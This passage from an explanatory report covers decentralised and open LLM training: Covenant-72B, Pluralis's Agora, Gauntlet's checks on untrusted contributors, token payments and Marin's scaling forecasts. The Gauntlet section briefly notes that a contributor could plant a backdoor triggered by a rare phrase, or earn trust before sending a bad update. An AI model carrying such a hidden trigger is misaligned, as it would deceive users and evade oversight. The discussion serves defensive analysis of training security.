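|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25 | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
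| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 50 | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25 | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 32 | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 overall and slightly worse than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did much better than the other two internet-trained models. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all seven tests than Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text, and Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU.

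The comparison uses the same test questions and scoring method for every model, and the three largest models are similar in size. It does not control for training text, tokenisers or training settings, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. Just before the end of training, Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both K2 and Llama 2 70B. The organisers then trained it on another 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, about a quarter of it instructions with answers, and its score rose to 67.1. Its lead on this test therefore comes more from the choice of text than from the training method.

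Consilience's poor scores are also hard to interpret. Its training text included computer code and many languages besides English, while the tests are all in English. A single run doesn't show how much the training text, rather than the compression, lowered the scores.

The data-centre models were old as well. Llama 2 dates from July 2023, more than two and a half years before the Covenant-72B paper, and K2 from 2024. Developers had since learned a great deal about selecting text, and Covenant-72B benefited because most of its text came from DCLM, a filtered web collection published in 2024. The table is good evidence that a model trained over the internet can reach the level of older data-centre models of its size. Measuring how much the internet method reduces quality would require training the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same text in a data centre, which would be as expensive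 as the original run.

Results for the fine-tuned chat versions are also mixed. Covenant's chat version scored higher than K2's on following precise instructions (64.7% against 45.5%) and competition mathematics (26.3% against 19.1%), but lower on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0% against 69.8%). These scores also depend on the choice of fine-tuning data, so they are even weaker evidence about pretraining over the internet.

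### Agora: splitting the model between participants

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce the need for fast connections but not for memory, because every participant must hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed a server with eight data-centre chips. A good gaming computer usually has one graphics card with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory.

Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, gives each participant only a few of the model's layers. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) explains the underlying technique, *pipeline parallelism*. A language model processes text one layer after another, so engineers can divide the layers into consecutive stages and put each stage on a different machine. The machines work like an assembly line, each processing a different piece of text at the same time.

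Pluralis-8B is split into seven stages, and several machines in each stage hold copies of the same layers. A small program called a trainer, which needs no GPU, sends a passage of text to a machine in the first stage, receives the result and forwards it to a machine in the second, and so on to the last stage, where the prediction is compared with the actual text. The trainer then goes back through the stages, and each machine calculates how its own layers should change. Trainers send more passages to faster machines and skip machines that have stopped responding.

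Blagoev and colleagues report that in the older SWARM method, a crash during the backward pass forces the whole computation to start again. Agora's trainers avoid much of this waste by keeping the results from each stage. A machine can discard its intermediate calculations as soon as it has sent its result, because the trainer will supply the input again for the backward pass. Every machine therefore has to do the forward calculation twice.

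Once the model is split, data has to travel between machines for every passage of text. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, one machine has to send the next machine results containing 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits in total. That takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit connection, while a middle-stage machine needs only about 0.3 seconds to process the passage. Agora restricts the layers during training so that everything they add to these results can be described by about 51 numbers per token. The sender transmits only those numbers, and the recipient reconstructs the rest exactly. This makes the message about 100 times smaller but limits what the layers can learn. The restricted model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, whereas the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion.

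Machines that hold the same stage of the model also have to keep their copies similar. Every 20 steps they average a different 5% of their weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. This runs in the background while training continues. Because the copies differ slightly between averages, the backward pass for each passage should use the same machines as its forward pass. In a trial with a billion-parameter model, using other machines for the backward pass left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, which is a large gap.

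Other researchers are combining the two approaches. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a divided model.

### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis trained the model for 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, with about 60 taking part at any one time. They joined 669 times and left 607 times. A new machine usually started with outdated weights, so it spent 400 steps only receiving averages and another 100 doing practice work that did not count. This took about seven hours, at about 50 seconds a step.

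Training continued despite these changes. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate trials with a billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging, and sped up again once the researchers removed the failing machines.

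Only 55% of the outside machines had consumer GPUs (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest had professional or data-centre cards. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system RAM, far more than a home computer, and a download speed of 703 megabits a second. Many contributors were evidently using servers, though much cheaper ones than Covenant-72B required.

Pluralis also ran 44 of the roughly 104 machines at work at a time. It alone ran the first and last stages, which accounted for 30% of the pooled computing power, and it kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. Only its machines calculated the averages, because an unreliable contributor could have spoiled them for everybody. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised in this respect.

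The system processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Per unit of theoretical computing power, this was 63% of the rate a data centre with H100 chips achieves when training Llama 3.1 8B. However, the comparison involves different models on different chips, and it leaves out the cost of electricity, hardware and the trainers' computers.

This 63% and Covenant-72B's 94.5% measure different things. Covenant's figure is the share of each round that a participant's chips spent computing, regardless of how efficiently they computed or whether the result was used. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator accepted updates from 16.9. If all of them worked equally hard, about 65% of their machine time went into computing that reached the model. This estimate is rough, because some of the rejected participants may have done little real work, but it suggests that both systems lose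 a substantial part of the computing power they gather.

Avraham and colleagues compared the model's loss with that of a reference model trained in a data centre. The two curves stayed close, with the reference slightly lower. Because the reference used the same compression and occasional averaging, the comparison isolates the effect of unreliable machines and slow connections, but it doesn't measure how much the compression itself reduces quality. The reference also stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The team judged the run by its loss because it wanted to test the system, not to build a competitive model.

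Avraham and colleagues argue that their method should become easier with larger models. If a model's layers are twice as wide, each boundary result contains twice as many numbers, but the calculations inside a stage increase fourfold, so the machines have more time to send each number. The same reasoning applies to connection delays, which mattered more than bandwidth in this run. Machines with delays of 60 to 80 milliseconds processed about 40% fewer passages than those with the shortest delays, although they also tended to have slower cards. The argument is sound for traffic between stages, but newcomers would have to download more weights, and a model with more stages would need more coordination. The run with 8.6 billion parameters therefore does not prove that Agora can train a model with hundreds of billions.

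### Who holds the finished model?

In the SparseLoCo and DiLoCo runs, every participant gets a complete copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues also published Covenant-72B's weights, including intermediate checkpoints, under the Apache licence. In Agora, an outside contributor has only one stage of the model at a time. Pluralis presents this as an advantage because the participants could sell access to a model that none of them can copy.

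A participant could still collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose a defence in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. At regular intervals, neighbouring stages apply a random transformation on one side of their boundary and its exact inverse on the other. The two cancel out, so the complete model works as before, but stages copied at different times no longer work together. Two small test models performed practically the same after 10,000 such changes. Repairing a mismatched set of stages by further training took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch.

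This defence protects the model from contributors but not necessarily from the organiser. Pluralis had machines in every stage of Pluralis-8B and saved their checkpoints in cloud storage, so it could have assembled the whole model.

Long and colleagues point out that the code and training text can remain public even if the weights do not, though the result would not be an open-weights model. They accept this because they think volunteers will never pay for very large training runs unless they can earn the money back. Covenant-72B's crypto token is another way to pay contributors, and it allows the weights to be released.

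## Admitting, checking and paying strangers who contribute compute

Unlike a company that trains a model in its own data centre, a group that accepts machines from strangers does not control every machine. A stranger may send useless updates because of a fault, copy someone else's update to collect the payment, damage the model on purpose, or disconnect halfway through a round. Averaging the updates adds to the danger because it can let one bad update dominate the result. If nineteen participants send updates of ordinary size and the twentieth sends one a thousand times larger, the average consists almost entirely of the twentieth's.

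### Approving participants in advance

The simplest precaution is to admit only people the organisers have approved. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience both worked this way, according to Lidin and colleagues. Organisers who know their participants can call them when a machine fails, and a participant they expel can't easily return under another name. The organisers still need technical checks, because an honest participant's machine can produce bad updates.

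Whitelisting limits a run to people whom the organisers know or have time to vet, and it lets the organisers refuse anyone for any reason. Open admission can exclude almost as many people through hardware requirements. Participants needed no approval to join Covenant-72B, but they did need a server with eight B200 chips, which few individuals own.

### Gauntlet: testing each update

Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which lets anyone submit updates and then tests them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it with a run that trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had proposed repeating part of a participant's calculation to see whether the result matched. That would penalise a participant who found a better way to do the work, for instance by processing more text than required. Gauntlet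 measures only whether an update improves the model. A round works as follows:

1. The validator checks whether updates arrived on time and in the right format. Participants also send a few of their model's parameters, which show whether their copy is up to date.
2. It picks some participants at random, five per round in the 2025 run, and tests each one's update separately on a small sample of text:

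   score = loss before the update − loss after the update

3. It repeats the test on text that it had assigned to that participant for training. If the update helps more on the assigned text than on the random text, the participant gets +1, and otherwise −1. The validator keeps a running average of these marks.
4. It ranks the tested participants by their scores on the random text and adjusts their long-term ratings, using a method designed for multiplayer games. Raw scores jump about from round to round, but the order of the participants is more stable.
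5. It multiplies each rating by the running average from step 3. The participants with the highest results, up to 20 in Covenant-72B, contribute to the shared model.
6. The software scales the chosen updates relative to their median size and averages them.

Suppose the model's loss is 2.500 on every sample, and three invented participants submit updates:

| Participant | What they did | Improvement on random text | Improvement on assigned text | Mark |
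|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Trained on her assigned text | 0.010 | 0.016 | +1 |
| Ben | Copied Ana's update | 0.010 | 0.009 | −1 |
| Cleo | Sent a harmful update | −0.030 | −0.031 | −1 |

Ben would do as well as Ana if updates were judged on the random text alone. His copying shows up on his assigned text, because Ana's update contains nothing learned from it. He will get +1 by luck in some rounds, but over time his average and his final result will both settle near zero, however good the updates he copies. Ana's average will approach 1. Cleo comes last in the ranking and soon drops out of the selection.

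The scaling in step 6 matters if Cleo's update gets through before her rating falls. If the three updates have sizes of 9, 10 and 1,000, the median is 10, and scaling hers down from 1,000 to 10 gives it about as much influence as the others.

Lidin and colleagues tested the ratings in a simulation. A participant that processed twice the usual amount of text earned a much higher rating than the others, and one whose model was three steps out of date quickly fell behind. During the first half of the 20,000-round live run, the model learned faster per step than a conventionally trained one, and the two finished with similar test scores. However, participants could process as much text as they liked, so the strangers' model may have taken considerably more compute to train.

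Gauntlet can miss some attacks. A participant could behave well for weeks to earn a high rating, then send a bad update in a round when the validator doesn't test it. An attacker might also train the model to misbehave only when its input contains a certain rare phrase, which would hardly affect the loss on ordinary text. The 2025 paper acknowledges both weaknesses in general terms, as a single bad update and as malicious behaviour that the tests do not detect.

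The validator is also a point of control. Bittensor allows several validators, and each must put up a *stake*, an amount of the network's crypto token that it can lose for dishonest work. But in the 2025 run, the one with the largest stake supplied the official checkpoints and the list of selected participants.

### Agora's Authorizer

Gauntlet's validator needs the whole model to measure its loss, but each participant in Agora holds only a few layers. Pluralis instead checks machines and their software before they join. A service called the Authorizer tests whether a machine is fast enough, whether other machines can reach it, and whether it runs an unmodified copy of Pluralis's program. For Pluralis-8B, a machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, with a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

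The Authorizer then assigns the machine to the stage of the model that most needs it and issues it a signed digital pass. Other machines can verify the pass themselves, so training data does not have to go through the Authorizer. A pass soon expires, and Pluralis can expel a participant by declining to renew it.

This protects the run only if the software check works. Pluralis's program shuts itself down if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds or if its gradients contain invalid values, but an attacker who got an altered program past the check could remove those rules. A test of the results, like Gauntlet's, does not depend on what software a participant runs.

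The Authorizer also leaves Pluralis with a lot of power. Pluralis sets the entry requirements, can change them during the run, and decides where each machine works. Because passes expire, the network could not continue for long without the Authorizer. Avraham and colleagues call it a "single admission and trust authority", but they eventually aim to do without central coordination.

Pluralis-8B was permissionless, but it had only 60 places for outsiders, which filled within two days. Contributors' programs sent 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses, and the Authorizer refused 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full. Only 208 addresses got in, typically after nearly six hours of trying. Altered or outdated programs, unreachable machines and invalid passwords together caused fewer than one refusal in 200, so either few people tried to cheat in this way or the check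 failed to detect them.

The Pluralis run had more willing contributors than its method could use. Pluralis limited the number of contributors partly because having more copies of a stage makes it harder to keep them all similar.

### Participants who come and go

The 669 joins and 607 departures in the Pluralis-8B run include machines that left and came back. Since 330 outside machines took part, each joined about twice on average. The run had some 60 places and lasted roughly five weeks, so the average stay was about three days. About 17 machines left each day, more than a quarter of those present. A new machine spent seven hours catching up, roughly a tenth of an average stay.

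The waiting list made this turnover, known as *churn*, easier to manage. When a machine left, another was usually ready to replace it, and the Authorizer could send the newcomer to the stage that had lost a machine. Throughout the run, each of the five stages open to outsiders held about a fifth of the outside machines.

Covenant-72B also kept a reserve, but about three of its 20 places were empty in an average round. Each participant processed about 12 million tokens per round, so an average round covered about 200 million tokens, compared with 236 million for a full one.

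The shortfall affected the learning-rate schedule as well as the finishing date. Covenant's organisers had planned to lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule, but it would have become very small while much of the text was still unused. They instead held it constant for 13,500 steps, which took more than six days. A data-centre operator knows how much text each step will cover and can plan the schedule accordingly.

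### Paying in crypto tokens

Contributors to Covenant-72B earned TAO, Bittensor's crypto token. Bittensor consists of *subnets*, separate projects that each receive a share of newly issued tokens, called *emissions*. A contributor's dollar income depends on the subnet's emissions, the contributor's share of them, and the market price of TAO.

In Gauntlet's 2025 design, the validator subtracts the lowest participant's score from everyone's and pays each participant in proportion to the square of the result. A participant with twice the adjusted score therefore earns four times as much. This encourages someone with ten GPUs to combine them into one strong participant instead of registering ten weak ones, which would give the validator more to test.

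The quality of the work has less influence on the other two factors. People who trade a subnet's token change the subnet's emissions, whether or not they know anything about its model. Stake also affects rewards. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a critical study of the whole network, treats the network's rewards as based on stake and proposes tying them more closely to performance.

The price of TAO can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2026 it dropped 10.9% in a day, which Brooks (2026), in *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*, attributes mainly to a retreat from cryptocurrencies in general. A contributor who rented a server for $900 a day and earned 3.3 TAO at $300 each would take in $990 a day. After a 10.9% fall, the same tokens would be worth $882, and the contributor would lose $18 a day. Contributors who rent would probably leave first, while those who own their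 servers might stay as long as their earnings covered the electricity.

Departures would partly correct the problem, because the remaining participants would share the same emissions. If 24 participants earned equal amounts and three left, the others would each receive about 14% more tokens, which would more than make up for the price fall. A moderate fall would therefore not necessarily end a run, but it could leave the run short of participants, and the organisers would have to extend the schedule again. A supercomputing grant is harder to obtain, but a market fall does not reduce the processor-hours it provides.

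### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI announced its break with Bittensor about a month after the Covenant-72B report appeared in March 2026. Less than a year earlier, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, had co-authored the paper on Gauntlet with Jacob Steeves, the Bittensor co-founder he now accused.

Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* describes these emissions as the team's income. Dare also accused Steeves of taking away the team's control of its discussion channels and selling tokens to pressure it. Steeves denied suspending emissions. He said he had sold some of his tokens in three Covenant subnets because those subnets were not running, and that the sales had affected their emissions just as anyone else's trades would. The Block reported that he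 put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

Even if Steeves used no special privilege, his reply confirms that a large investor can reduce a project's funding by selling its tokens. A team paid this way depends on investors' opinions as well as the quality of its work.

The dispute also cost people money who had no part in it. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and later to about $262, so contributors who had kept their earnings in TAO saw those earnings lose more than a fifth of their value. Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO for about $10.2 million, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*. The Covenant-72B run had already finished, so the fall does not show how contributors would react to one during training.

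Dare said his team would continue its work outside Bittensor and soon announce new projects. Steeves proposed a rule that would show investors well in advance when a subnet's owner was free to sell. To train a successor to Covenant-72B in the same way, the company would need a new source of payment for contributors.

### Keeping the weights from everyone

Pluralis wants contributors' pay to come from the model's users. That would fail if any participant had the full weights and could offer the model more cheaply or give it away, so Long and colleagues designed their Unextractable Protocol Models to prevent this.

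Changes to neighbouring stages can cancel out and still defeat copying. Suppose one stage produces the number 3 and the next multiplies it by 4, giving 12. The software doubles the first stage's output to 6 and halves the second stage's multiplier to 2. The result is still 12, but anyone who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 6. In a real model, the software uses large random matrices and then discards them. Newcomers must wait for two changes before they receive a stage, because neighbouring participants briefly know the latest matrix and could use it to match stages copied just before and after a change.

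An attacker therefore has to copy every stage within about three consecutive periods. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of success as:

probability ≈ (T − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S

Here T is the number of periods, p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. With ten stages, ten copies of each and 1,000 periods, an attacker with 0.1% of the machines has less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding. The approximation fails for larger attackers, but under the full formula an attacker with 5% is almost certain to succeed. The formula assumes that machines move to random stages in every period, so Long and colleagues suggest keeping each machine in its first stage.

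The team has so far tested the method only in simulations on a single machine. Small GPT-2-type models trained as well with the changes as without them, and training took only 1.6% longer. But the tests used an optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates) that suits the method. Pluralis-8B used a different one, AdamW, so the tests do not show that the method would have worked in that run.

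Unlike users of an open-weights release, users of a model protected in this way can't run it on their own computers, adapt it as they like or keep it if the network closes. It is a paid service, much like a company's closed model, although the income goes to the contributors.

Long and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would hinder safety tests and might protect people who run harmful services. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model and enforce rules for its use. An open-weights model is equally hard to withdraw, but anyone can study it.

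Covenant-72B's organisers could publish the weights because the funding came from a token that people can trade without using the model. But anyone can run Covenant-72B without paying the network, so its contributors would not necessarily earn anything if it became popular.

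## Making training runs repeatable: the Marin project

Covenant AI finished one large model and then had to find a new way to pay for another, but the Marin project has trained several in a row. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, hoping to train a fully open model that matched Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. At first, a single engineer looked after improvised runs on borrowed chips. Two years later, the team does large runs and publicly forecasts their results before starting them.

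### Research in public

Marin's researchers plan their work on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Someone who wants to test an idea opens an *issue*, a public discussion page, and labels it as an experiment. Under Marin's guidelines, an experiment is a test of a hypothesis and should come with enough background for anyone who has built language models to follow it. The researcher submits the code for review and runs it, and a public website shows the loss and other measurements as they come in.

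The issue stays online whatever the result. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to their issues, logs and conclusions, such as the finding that keeping some of a web page's formatting helps when turning the page into training text. The list includes unfinished work and a result described in a note as a "loose end".

虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) points out that BigScience and Ai2 had already published logs and checkpoints. But Marin publishes everything by default, before it knows whether a run will succeed, so other researchers can see the failed attempts that papers usually leave out. Gonzalo Benegas, a former academic who works on Marin's DNA model, told Bushwick (*Meet Our Team*, 2026) that the team can share knowledge faster than universities do because it does not have to wait for peer review.

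Working in public also attracts contributions that take more time than they save. Marin accepts code written with AI agents, but not code that an agent produced in one attempt, because its staff could get the same code from their own agents and would still have to review the contribution.

### Two improvised runs

The Marin team trained its first model, Marin 8B, on TPUs from the Google programme that had also supplied EleutherAI. The team started before settling on a recipe and planned to add better text during training. It called this the "Tootsie Roll" process, after a sweet whose makers mix some of each day's batch into the next.

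The Marin team admits in its retrospective that it improvised much of the run. After about 3.7 trillion tokens it was running out of its preferred web text, so it began to lower the learning rate, as developers do near the end of training. Then it got more time on the chips, raised the rate again and trained on a different collection of text, up to a total of about 12.7 trillion tokens. Along the way it noticed that it had been using a setting meant for Llama 2, an older model.

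Marin 8B came out in May 2025. It scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 tests, the same on two and lower on three. According to the retrospective, both public training text and Llama's training text contain questions from many of these tests. The results show that the two models are close but are a poor measure of how good either one is.

The team then used the same recipe for a model with 32 billion parameters. Training began on *preemptible* chips, which a cloud company can take back at short notice, and moved to reserved ones when the spare capacity ran out. The loss repeatedly jumped and then recovered. Marin's retrospective on this model describes several attempts to prevent the jumps by shrinking or skipping unusually large updates. Liang had posted the loss curve publicly, and outsiders offered advice. According to Marin's public log, some people said the run was doomed, while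 others thought it was probably fine.

After 80,000 steps, the loss jumped and did not fully recover. The team tried rebuilding the optimiser's records and then switching to a different optimiser, but neither worked for long. A known technique called QK-Norm solved the problem. In the attention step, a model compares lists of numbers, called queries and keys, that it calculates for each token. If these numbers grow too large, the comparison produces extreme results and training can become unstable. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the comparison. The team added it to the partly trained model instead of starting again. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps stopped.

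The team knew about QK-Norm but left it out because the 8B run and trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly. Smooth earlier runs evidently don't guarantee that the next one will be stable, especially if they were too short for a problem to appear.

Two more mistakes spoiled the final phase. Questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, had slipped into the training text without some of the markings used in the standard version. Because of this mismatch, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on the standard version, although training on the test questions should have raised its score. The program that shuffled the training text had also left similar passages close together.

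The team repeated the whole phase with different mathematics text and better shuffling of the data, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The discarded attempt had covered 1.07 trillion tokens, which by the compute rule took about two-thirds as much compute as training GPT-3.

The finished model averaged 65.2% on 19 tests. Ai2's Olmo 2 32B, the best earlier fully open model according to Marin, averaged 63.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 68.1%. The account Google published in December 2025 presented the run as evidence that a small team can train a serious model. Nine months later, Hall wrote that one full-time person is not enough to look after a large run on interruptible chips. His view is consistent with the good result, because nobody could have promised that result or a finishing date when the run began.

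### From one employee to ten

In the summer of 2025, while Marin's students were away on internships and holidays, the project was down to one full-time engineer. Around that time Jeff Hammerbacher, the chief executive of Open Athena, offered to take it in. He, David Siegel and two others had founded the non-profit in 2024 to give academics access to the most advanced AI. Marin accepted and continued to work in public. Tim O'Donnell, who works on protein models at Open Athena, called the organisation a "third space between academia and industry" in an October interview with Bushwick (2026), also titled *Meet our team*, meaning that it shares its work as a university would but has resources that few university labs can get.

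As the staff grew to ten, they could specialise. For the 535B model, Larry Dial led the work on the design and training recipe, while Will Held found most of the text and tested how to mix it. Mark Muchane, who joined only weeks before the launch, contributed to the data preparation and the low-level code for the chips. Hall missed all the preparations, first because of a family holiday and then a long illness. He is proud that his absence barely affected the project. EleutherAI's largest model, by contrast, had depended heavily on one lead developer.

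| Model | Chips | Full-time staff | Compute (FLOPs) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B, May 2025 | Google's TPUs, on loan | A small Stanford team | 6 × 10²³ | At least equal to Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests |
| Marin 32B, 2025 | Google's TPUs, at first preemptible | One | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Better than Olmo 2 32B on 14 of 19 tests |
| Delphi suite, May 2026 | Google's TPUs | Growing | 10²³ for the largest model | Final loss within 0.2% of the forecast |
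| 129B-A16B, May 2026 | Google's TPUs | Growing | 10²³ | Final loss within 1% of the forecast |
| Snowball 67B-A2B, October 2026 | Google's TPUs | About ten | 1.2 × 10²³ | Final loss within 1% of the forecast; base model better than Marin 32B |
| 535B-A23B, pretraining finished November 2026 | 768 NVIDIA GB200s at CoreWeave | Ten | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Base model trained; post-training still to come |

Marin's models grew steadily in parameter count, but the compute used to train them fell before it rose. The three large runs after the 32B model each used about a tenth of its compute, while the team learned how to train mixture-of-experts models and predict their results. The 535B run then used only about twice as much compute as the 32B run, but about twenty times as much as any of Marin's earlier mixture-of-experts runs.

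### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A model's final loss tends to fall smoothly as developers increase the compute. Researchers often describe the curve with three numbers:

**loss = E + A × C^(−α)**

C is the compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can predict every word of a text. A and α determine how large the remaining part is and how fast it shrinks as compute grows. A team trains several small models, finds the values of E, A and α that best fit the models' losses, and uses the formula to predict the loss of a much larger one. Engineers call the small models a *scaling ladder*.

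Suppose three runs with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs end with losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80% as much. If the pattern continues, the next two increases will lower it by 0.26 and 0.20, so a run with 10²³ FLOPs should end at about 2.32. In this example E is 1.50 and α is about 0.1.

The forecast is only useful if the large model follows the same recipe as the small ones. Marin built its Delphi suite, modelled partly on Pythia, to provide such a recipe. For each of several compute budgets, the team trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training text. The recipe also includes formulas for settings such as the learning rate, so nobody has to guess them for a larger model.

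Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model and the suite it belongs to, reports the main test. The team used runs with 300 times less compute to forecast the final loss of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The team had published the forecast in advance, so it could not choose a curve to fit the result.

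The next test was harder because the 129B model had a mixture-of-experts design. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. A summary published with Liang's post reports that the final loss was lower, and Hall says it was within 1% of the forecast, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

A 1% error in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the invented example above, a team would need about a third more compute to lower the final loss of 2.32 by 1%, and only about 6% more to lower it by 0.2%. Three accurate forecasts from one team are also not enough to establish how large the next error might be. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, used simulated data resembling Pythia's to show that the usual error margins are too narrow when researchers extend a curve well beyond the compute they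 have tested.

Loss is also easier to forecast than test scores. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs score close to chance on tests such as MMLU, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer starts to improve with much less compute. Marin therefore forecasts this probability, then converts it into a test score using the relationship between the two in other developers' models.

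*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies the same idea during a run. It fits a curve to the loss measurements from the first part of the run and predicts the final loss, so a team could stop an unpromising experiment early.

### Planning the 535B run

The Huang Foundation's gift of compute made a much larger model possible. Open Athena announced the gift together with the 535B run, but Hall says it supports a year of computing, starting with that run.

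Dial writes that the aim was to train the best possible model by December on 768 GB200 chips due on 15 July. The plan allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 as a reserve. CoreWeave, whose late deliveries had delayed EleutherAI in 2021, supplied the chips several weeks early.

Every week before the launch, the team asked whether another week of speeding up the software would lead to a better model by the deadline. With 80 days of training planned, a week of that work would have had to make training almost 10% faster to make up for the lost time. The team also had less reason to wait because it could improve the software after the launch.

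Actual training speed mattered more than theoretical efficiency. In theory, the 129B design needed 6.7 times less compute than the Delphi recipe for the same result. The gain was 3.6-fold on Google's older TPUs because they ran the new design less efficiently.

Moving from Google's chips to NVIDIA's added to the work. In each layer of the 535B model, each token passes through 8 of 384 specialised parts, or *experts*, which are spread across different chips. 虎嗅网 reports that the team had to write its own code to send tokens to the experts, because the available software for NVIDIA chips was immature. An expert that received too many tokens skipped some, and the team tried to keep skipped tokens to about 3%.

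Before launching the main run, the team trained four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters to look for faults. According to 虎嗅网, this took about 1% of the compute planned for the main run. In one test, the team left out a small penalty on extreme predictions, and the loss rose sharply in models that had trained on a lot of text. The team had made the penalty standard after a related problem in the 8B run, and the new test confirmed that the larger model needed it.

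Dial worried most about problems that nobody had thought to test for, so the team used the new chips as much as possible before the launch and looked through the results by hand. They found a calculation error that occurred about once in 10,000 steps, and in only one run out of ten. The error would probably not have appeared in a short trial, but it might have in a run of hundreds of thousands of steps.

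The team also avoided designs that differed much from its last two mixture-of-experts models, because those models had trained without a single jump in the loss. Dial argues that this caution suits Marin's purpose. Developers who want their model to be the public's first choice may have to take risks, because such a model is worth little unless it is the best available. Marin wants to approach the best models and study how they work, so a slightly weaker model is still valuable, while a failed run would be a disaster.

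Open Athena published a forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, which measures how well a model predicts text from many kinds of source. Open Athena calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to improve the model during training, and the team did change the mixture of text. A result worse than the forecast would therefore indicate a problem, but a better one would not show whether the formula or the improvements were responsible. About two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions.

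He also called the run "almost boringly" uneventful. One reason is Iris, Marin's worldwide scheduler, which restarts a job without human help when a machine fails. Hall reports that the team had not needed to set up an alarm to call engineers at night. During the 32B run, a person had spent the summer moving the model between groups of chips. Iris also suits a ladder of small experiments, because each can run wherever there is room. Since each job can stay in one data centre, Iris does not require slow-link training methods such as SparseLoCo.

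Pretraining ran from mid-August to 5 November, about 80 days, as planned. Open Athena had announced a finishing date of 1 December. The forecast and the ladder let a ten-person team commit to a date and a minimum result before using more than a small part of the compute, though some risks remained.

Other projects at Open Athena can reuse this software. MarinDNA, a one-billion-parameter model of genetic sequences, runs on the same platform. Open Athena says MarinDNA rivals a 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, another DNA model, after training with nearly 2,000 times less compute.

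### Too few tasks for post-training

Marin has found post-training much harder to plan. Its 8B base model beat Llama's on most tests, but the instruction-following version averaged 46.2% on eight tests of such models, against 51.9% for an openly post-trained version of Llama 3.1. The 32B model had no instruction-following version when the team released it.

Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, attributes the difficulty to a lack of suitable material. People have spent decades putting text online for their own reasons, so anyone who trains a base model can draw on archives such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. But reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly, and hardly anyone has had a reason to record those.

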